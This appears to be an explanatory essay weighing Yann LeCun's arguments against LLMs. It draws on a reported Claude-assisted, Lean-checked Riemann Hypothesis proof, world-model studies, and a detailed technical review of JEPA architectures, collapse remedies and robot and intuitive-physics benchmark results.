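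Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested chaining together a particular construction about √X times when dealing with numbers up to X, a length Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

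Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. An earlier attempt gives his argument some support. In August, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem about primes, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. But Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, notes that Alpöge used a different model, also unreleased. Because both the model and the guidance changed, nobody can say how much each contributed. Alpöge's account also makes clear that Claude supplied ideas as well as labour.

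The proof counts against the compounding-error argument. A single invalid line among its 17 million would have led a checker to reject it. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, even a 50% chance of success would have required an error rate of about four in 100 million lines. Such a long proof is feasible because Lean flags bad steps, so the model can repair them.

The result is less damaging to LeCun's claims about search, because Claude proposed steps and Lean checked them, so the system had the two components he asks for. He can say that this was not a pure LLM, and that mathematics is unusual in having a perfect checker. But he can't easily say any more that searching in tokens is too primitive to solve very hard problems. He also told Manyika that AI systems would long remain like PhD students working under an adviser, even if they became better than people at individual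 problems. Alpöge's account fits that description fairly well, although the AI seems to have completed the work.

When Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied sarcastically that he had just learned we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). He repeated his comparison with teenage drivers and added that robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports the same joke, along with the opposite view from Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, LeCun's former employer.

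LeCun's reply to Musk is fair. He had exempted mathematics and code well before the proof, so he was not inventing an excuse. But the reply doesn't address the question of search. The lack of Level 5 cars also isn't specific evidence against LLMs, since companies have spent many years on self-driving systems built in other ways and those haven't reached Level 5 either.

### The object on the table

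LeCun made his most famous failed prediction while arguing about common sense. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which obviously moves the object too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 easily handled this kind of question about a year later. Current models also handle trays, trolleys, moving trains and other variations that LeCun never mentioned, so even if a model had read the answer in a transcript of the podcast, that wouldn't explain much.

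A language model can learn a fact from text that doesn't state it, and LeCun was wrong to assume otherwise. Few people write that objects move with the table beneath them, but many write about a waiter who stumbles with a full tray, or a lamp that falls when someone drags a desk. To predict such stories well, a model has to capture the pattern behind them.

LeCun makes the argument more carefully and more convincingly in his 2022 paper. He accepts that LLMs have absorbed a surprising amount of background knowledge, but calls their common sense "very shallow" because they have no direct experience of the world. Knowing that the object will move is different from knowing how hard to push before it tips over. He also told Manyika that developers patch the gaps by training on experts' answers, but that experts can't cover every question, so a system that seemed brilliant suddenly "looks totally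 stupid". Because this is a claim about reliability, one correct answer about a table doesn't refute it.

### World models inside LLMs

Whether this knowledge is shallow depends on what next-token training builds inside the network. Researchers have studied this with small models in settings where the true state of the world is known.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on the move lists of millions of games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet almost every move the network predicted was legal. The researchers then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the board from the first one's internal numbers, and it got fewer than 2% of squares wrong. Because this could be a coincidence, they also edited those numbers to represent a different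 board. The predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, which means the network was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

The Othello result is close to a counterexample to LeCun's view, because predicting tokens produced a model of the board. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the results were different in a messier setting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The networks gave legal directions nearly 100% of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds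 of its trips. A network trained on random routes did much better.

The taxi study is good evidence for LeCun's worry that a model can predict almost perfectly and still have a poor grasp of what it describes. But the network trained on random routes did better, even though it used the same next-token method and differed only in its data. The other network's failure was therefore at least partly due to having too few unusual routes in its training data. Both studies used small networks trained for a single task, so neither settles what a frontier LLM has learned.

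In a paper posted on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This supports LeCun's view that size is a poor substitute for the right training, but the comparison does not show that the LLM lacks a picture of the world altogether.

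## JEPA, the method LeCun proposes instead

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a complete agent that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. He also proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a way to train the world model that makes these predictions. Researchers have since built and tested many JEPAs, but much of the agent has not been built.

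### One decision, module by module

The agent has six modules. Suppose its owner wants it to put a cup on a shelf. The configurator prepares the other five modules for the task, for example by making perception concentrate on the cup and the shelf. Perception turns the camera image into a representation of the current state, s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one:

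s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), which is higher for worse states, and adds these numbers up. Designers fix part of the cost in advance, such as a penalty for dangerous force, and the agent can't change it. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate costs further ahead by training on states and costs stored in short-term memory. The actor adjusts its proposed actions repeatedly to lower the total until it has a good plan. The robot then carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again and makes a new plan.

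LeCun acknowledges that control engineers have planned this way for decades. His agent differs in that it learns its world model and part of its cost function from data. Because planning every movement is slow, he also proposes training a separate network on finished plans until it can produce good actions directly, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking.

The biggest gap in the proposal is the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he leaves open how it could learn to do so. For a job like clearing a dinner table, choosing the subgoals may be most of the difficulty. He also says little about how the memory would represent beliefs about the world.

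### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA trains on pairs of related data, x and y. For example, x could be a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road and y the next few seconds. An encoder turns each into a representation, and a predictor tries to get from one to the other:

1. s_x = Enc(x) and s_y = Enc(y)
2. ŝ_y = Pred(s_x, z)
3. error = ‖s_y − ŝ_y‖²

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the prediction error. The extra input z can be an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel. It can also be a latent variable, which represents something that can't be determined from x, such as whether the driver will go left (z = 0) or right (z = 1). The encoder can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the leaves on the trees, so the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

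Leaving out detail doesn't solve the problem of the fork, though. Without a latent variable, a JEPA makes only one prediction. If its representation includes the car's position, the prediction with the lowest squared error is still halfway between the two roads, as it is with pixels. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, two of the best-documented JEPAs, have no latent variable of this kind.

JEPA also has a problem, called collapse, that ordinary prediction of pixels or words avoids. If the encoder produces the same list of numbers, c, for every input and the predictor always outputs c, the error is ‖c − c‖² = 0 even though the network has learned nothing. This can't happen when a network predicts the data itself, because the data are fixed, whereas a JEPA's targets depend on its own encoder. In a milder form of collapse, representations vary in only a few of their dimensions and lose most of the information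 about the input.

### Two ways to prevent collapse

One remedy uses two copies of the encoder. In I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, a "student" encoder sees data with parts hidden, while a "teacher" encoder sees the missing parts and supplies the target. Training changes only the student directly. After each step, the program moves the teacher's internal numbers slightly towards the student's:

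teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student, with α just below 1

The student can't immediately make the target easier to predict, which usually prevents collapse in practice. But a constant encoder would still have zero error, so the formula doesn't rule out collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

The other remedy adds a penalty for uninformative representations. VICReg, which LeCun favoured in 2022, penalises any component of the representation that varies too little across a batch of inputs. An encoder whose output is constant gets the full penalty. VICReg also pushes the correlations between components towards zero, so that they don't all carry the same information.

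LeJEPA uses a newer penalty, SIGReg, which pushes the representations to form a round cloud that is densest at the center (an isotropic Gaussian distribution). Because it is hard to check the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions, SIGReg projects it onto many random lines, compares each projection with a bell curve, and averages the differences. A theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole cloud has the intended shape. The training objective is prediction error + λ × SIGReg, with one main setting, λ, to tune.

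Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape minimises the expected error when simple methods later use the representations for tasks not known in advance. That is a better justification than the teacher method has, but it doesn't show that the shape is best for planning. Their experiments also bear on efficiency, since a LeJEPA model trained only on galaxy images classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, much larger projects that trained on ordinary photographs.

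### Planning a trip to Paris

A user can plan with a trained JEPA by supplying a picture of the goal. The program encodes the picture and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar representation. LeWorldModel's planner starts with 300 random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the best 30. It then draws 300 new sequences similar to those and repeats the process up to 30 times. LeCun prefers gradient-based search to this kind of trial and error inside the model.

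Such a search works only over short periods. In talks, LeCun often uses the example of a trip from New York to Paris. Even at one decision a second, a ten-hour journey would involve 36,000 decisions, and nobody can plan them all before leaving the office. A person first decides to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and finding a taxi, which means standing up and walking to the door.

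LeCun's hierarchical JEPA would stack several world models to do the same. The upper ones predict further ahead in less detail, so they can estimate when the taxi will arrive without predicting each traffic light. An "action" at an upper level is a condition for the level below to meet, such as being at the airport by six. The lower level searches for actions that reduce the distance from that condition. The first open question LeCun listed about his proposal in 2022 was whether such a hierarchy could learn from video. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel each plan at only one level.

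### Robots after 62 hours of practice

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real robots. They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included the arm's movements, but the training used no labels for the task or for success.

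The researchers ran the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that outputs actions directly. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on Droid. In the second laboratory they also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on Droid. Each result from a single laboratory is based on ten trials.

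| Task | Octo (both labs) | V-JEPA 2 (both labs) | Cosmos (second lab) | V-JEPA 2 (second lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The comparison with Cosmos supports LeCun's claim that generating detail wastes computation. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 was therefore about 150 times faster per candidate, though partly because Cosmos is a larger network. Neither rival was very strong, since Octo dates from 2024 and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

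V-JEPA 2 also relied on human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal, doing the job of the missing configurator. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

The paper also reports that the model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead, because it predicts each state from the one before. LeCun criticizes LLMs for the same problem. The robot limits these errors by observing its surroundings again after each action, much as an LLM limits its own by checking its work, so error accumulation isn't a reason to prefer JEPA to LLMs.

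V-JEPA 2 trained on only 62 hours of robot data, but it had already trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. As with the teenage driver, whether it learns efficiently depends on whether the earlier training counts.

Much of the video may have been unnecessary, since expanding the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos improved average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. But nobody has shown that the robot would do as well with an encoder trained on only as much video as a child sees.

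### Physics from watching video

More direct evidence about learning from small amounts of data comes from a test psychologists use with babies. Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured its prediction error on each. The model passed if the impossible clip produced the larger error.

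V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on a benchmark called IntPhys, but only 66% and 62% of the time on two others, where guessing would give 50%. A video model that predicts pixels and two LLMs that accept video did little better than an untrained network, though the researchers tested the LLMs differently, by asking them in words which clip was impossible. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't show that LLMs or pixel predictors can't learn physics.

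A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on IntPhys. By LeCun's count, 128 hours is about 12 days of a small child's waking time. But the model was trained on each video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of footage in total. This is good evidence that a JEPA can learn from little data but needs a great deal of repetition to do so.

V-JEPA's knowledge was also uneven. It did well on whether objects keep existing, but was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor, Florian Bordes and colleagues found in 2025 that most models scored near chance, while people were nearly perfect.

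*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, questions whether watching is enough. Garrido and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that the model may have seen too few collisions or may need a hierarchy, but they also allow that a learner may have to handle objects itself. If so, JEPA needs not only better video but also actions, which the robot experiments add.

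### Smaller JEPAs

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) applied SIGReg to a world model with only 15 million parameters, which trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. The model compresses each video frame into 192 numbers. They trained a separate copy for each of four simulated tasks and compared them with DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder trained on 124 million pictures. LeWorldModel did better at pushing a T-shaped block and moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

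LeWorldModel also did worse on the simplest task, steering a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be the cause, because it forces the representations to spread out in many dimensions even when the scene can vary in only a few. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, finishing a plan in under a second.

This saves computing power and general training data, but it isn't human-level learning efficiency. The model trained on 20,000 expert demonstrations, or about 3.9 million steps, to learn to push one block, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead.

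A successor, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), trains the world model together with a component that proposes actions. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, up from 10.9%. It still fails on more than half of long tasks, as one would expect without a working hierarchy.

### How JEPA compares with its rivals

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with video systems built on LLMs by having each predict what a cook would do one second later. V-JEPA 2 had the right action in its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, versus 27.6% for PlausiVL, an LLM-based system with eight times as many parameters. But PlausiVL dates from 2024, and LLMs have improved a great deal since.

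Language-based models are ahead on robot control. In December 2026, 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* reported results for JEPA Dots, a robot model with 39 million parameters. It keeps the user's instruction out of its world model, because what happens when a robot lifts a red cup doesn't depend on which cup the user asked for. JEPA Dots still outscored two small robot models built on language models, completing 84.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with spoken-style instructions, compared with their published scores of 78.7% and 82.8%.

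Larger models do better on LIBERO. In 2025, Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang reported a score of 97.1% with a model built on an LLM, though it has about 180 times as many parameters as JEPA Dots. So JEPA does well for its size, but these scores don't show that it needs fewer demonstrations.

Generative world models can also support planning over much longer periods than JEPAs have managed. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained an agent entirely on recorded play of the video game Minecraft. The agent practised inside a generative world model and learned to mine diamonds, though it rarely succeeded. Mining diamonds can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Maes and colleagues point out that many such systems rely on rewards in their training data, which LeWorldModel does not use.

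Other companies are pursuing generation at a larger scale. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates video and three-dimensional scenes piece by piece and performs better with more training computation. The company intends such models to help robots plan, but World Labs and the JEPA researchers haven't tested their systems on the same tasks.

雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that Pascale Fung of LeCun's AMI Labs still sees a structural advantage in JEPA over generative world models. The robot tests support an advantage in planning speed. The closest thing to an equal test of learning from little data is Aw and colleagues' comparison on children's video. Predicting pixels did better there, although the tests may have suited that method.

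AMI Labs may have stronger evidence that outsiders can't yet see. It is among the developers that reveal little about their progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article.
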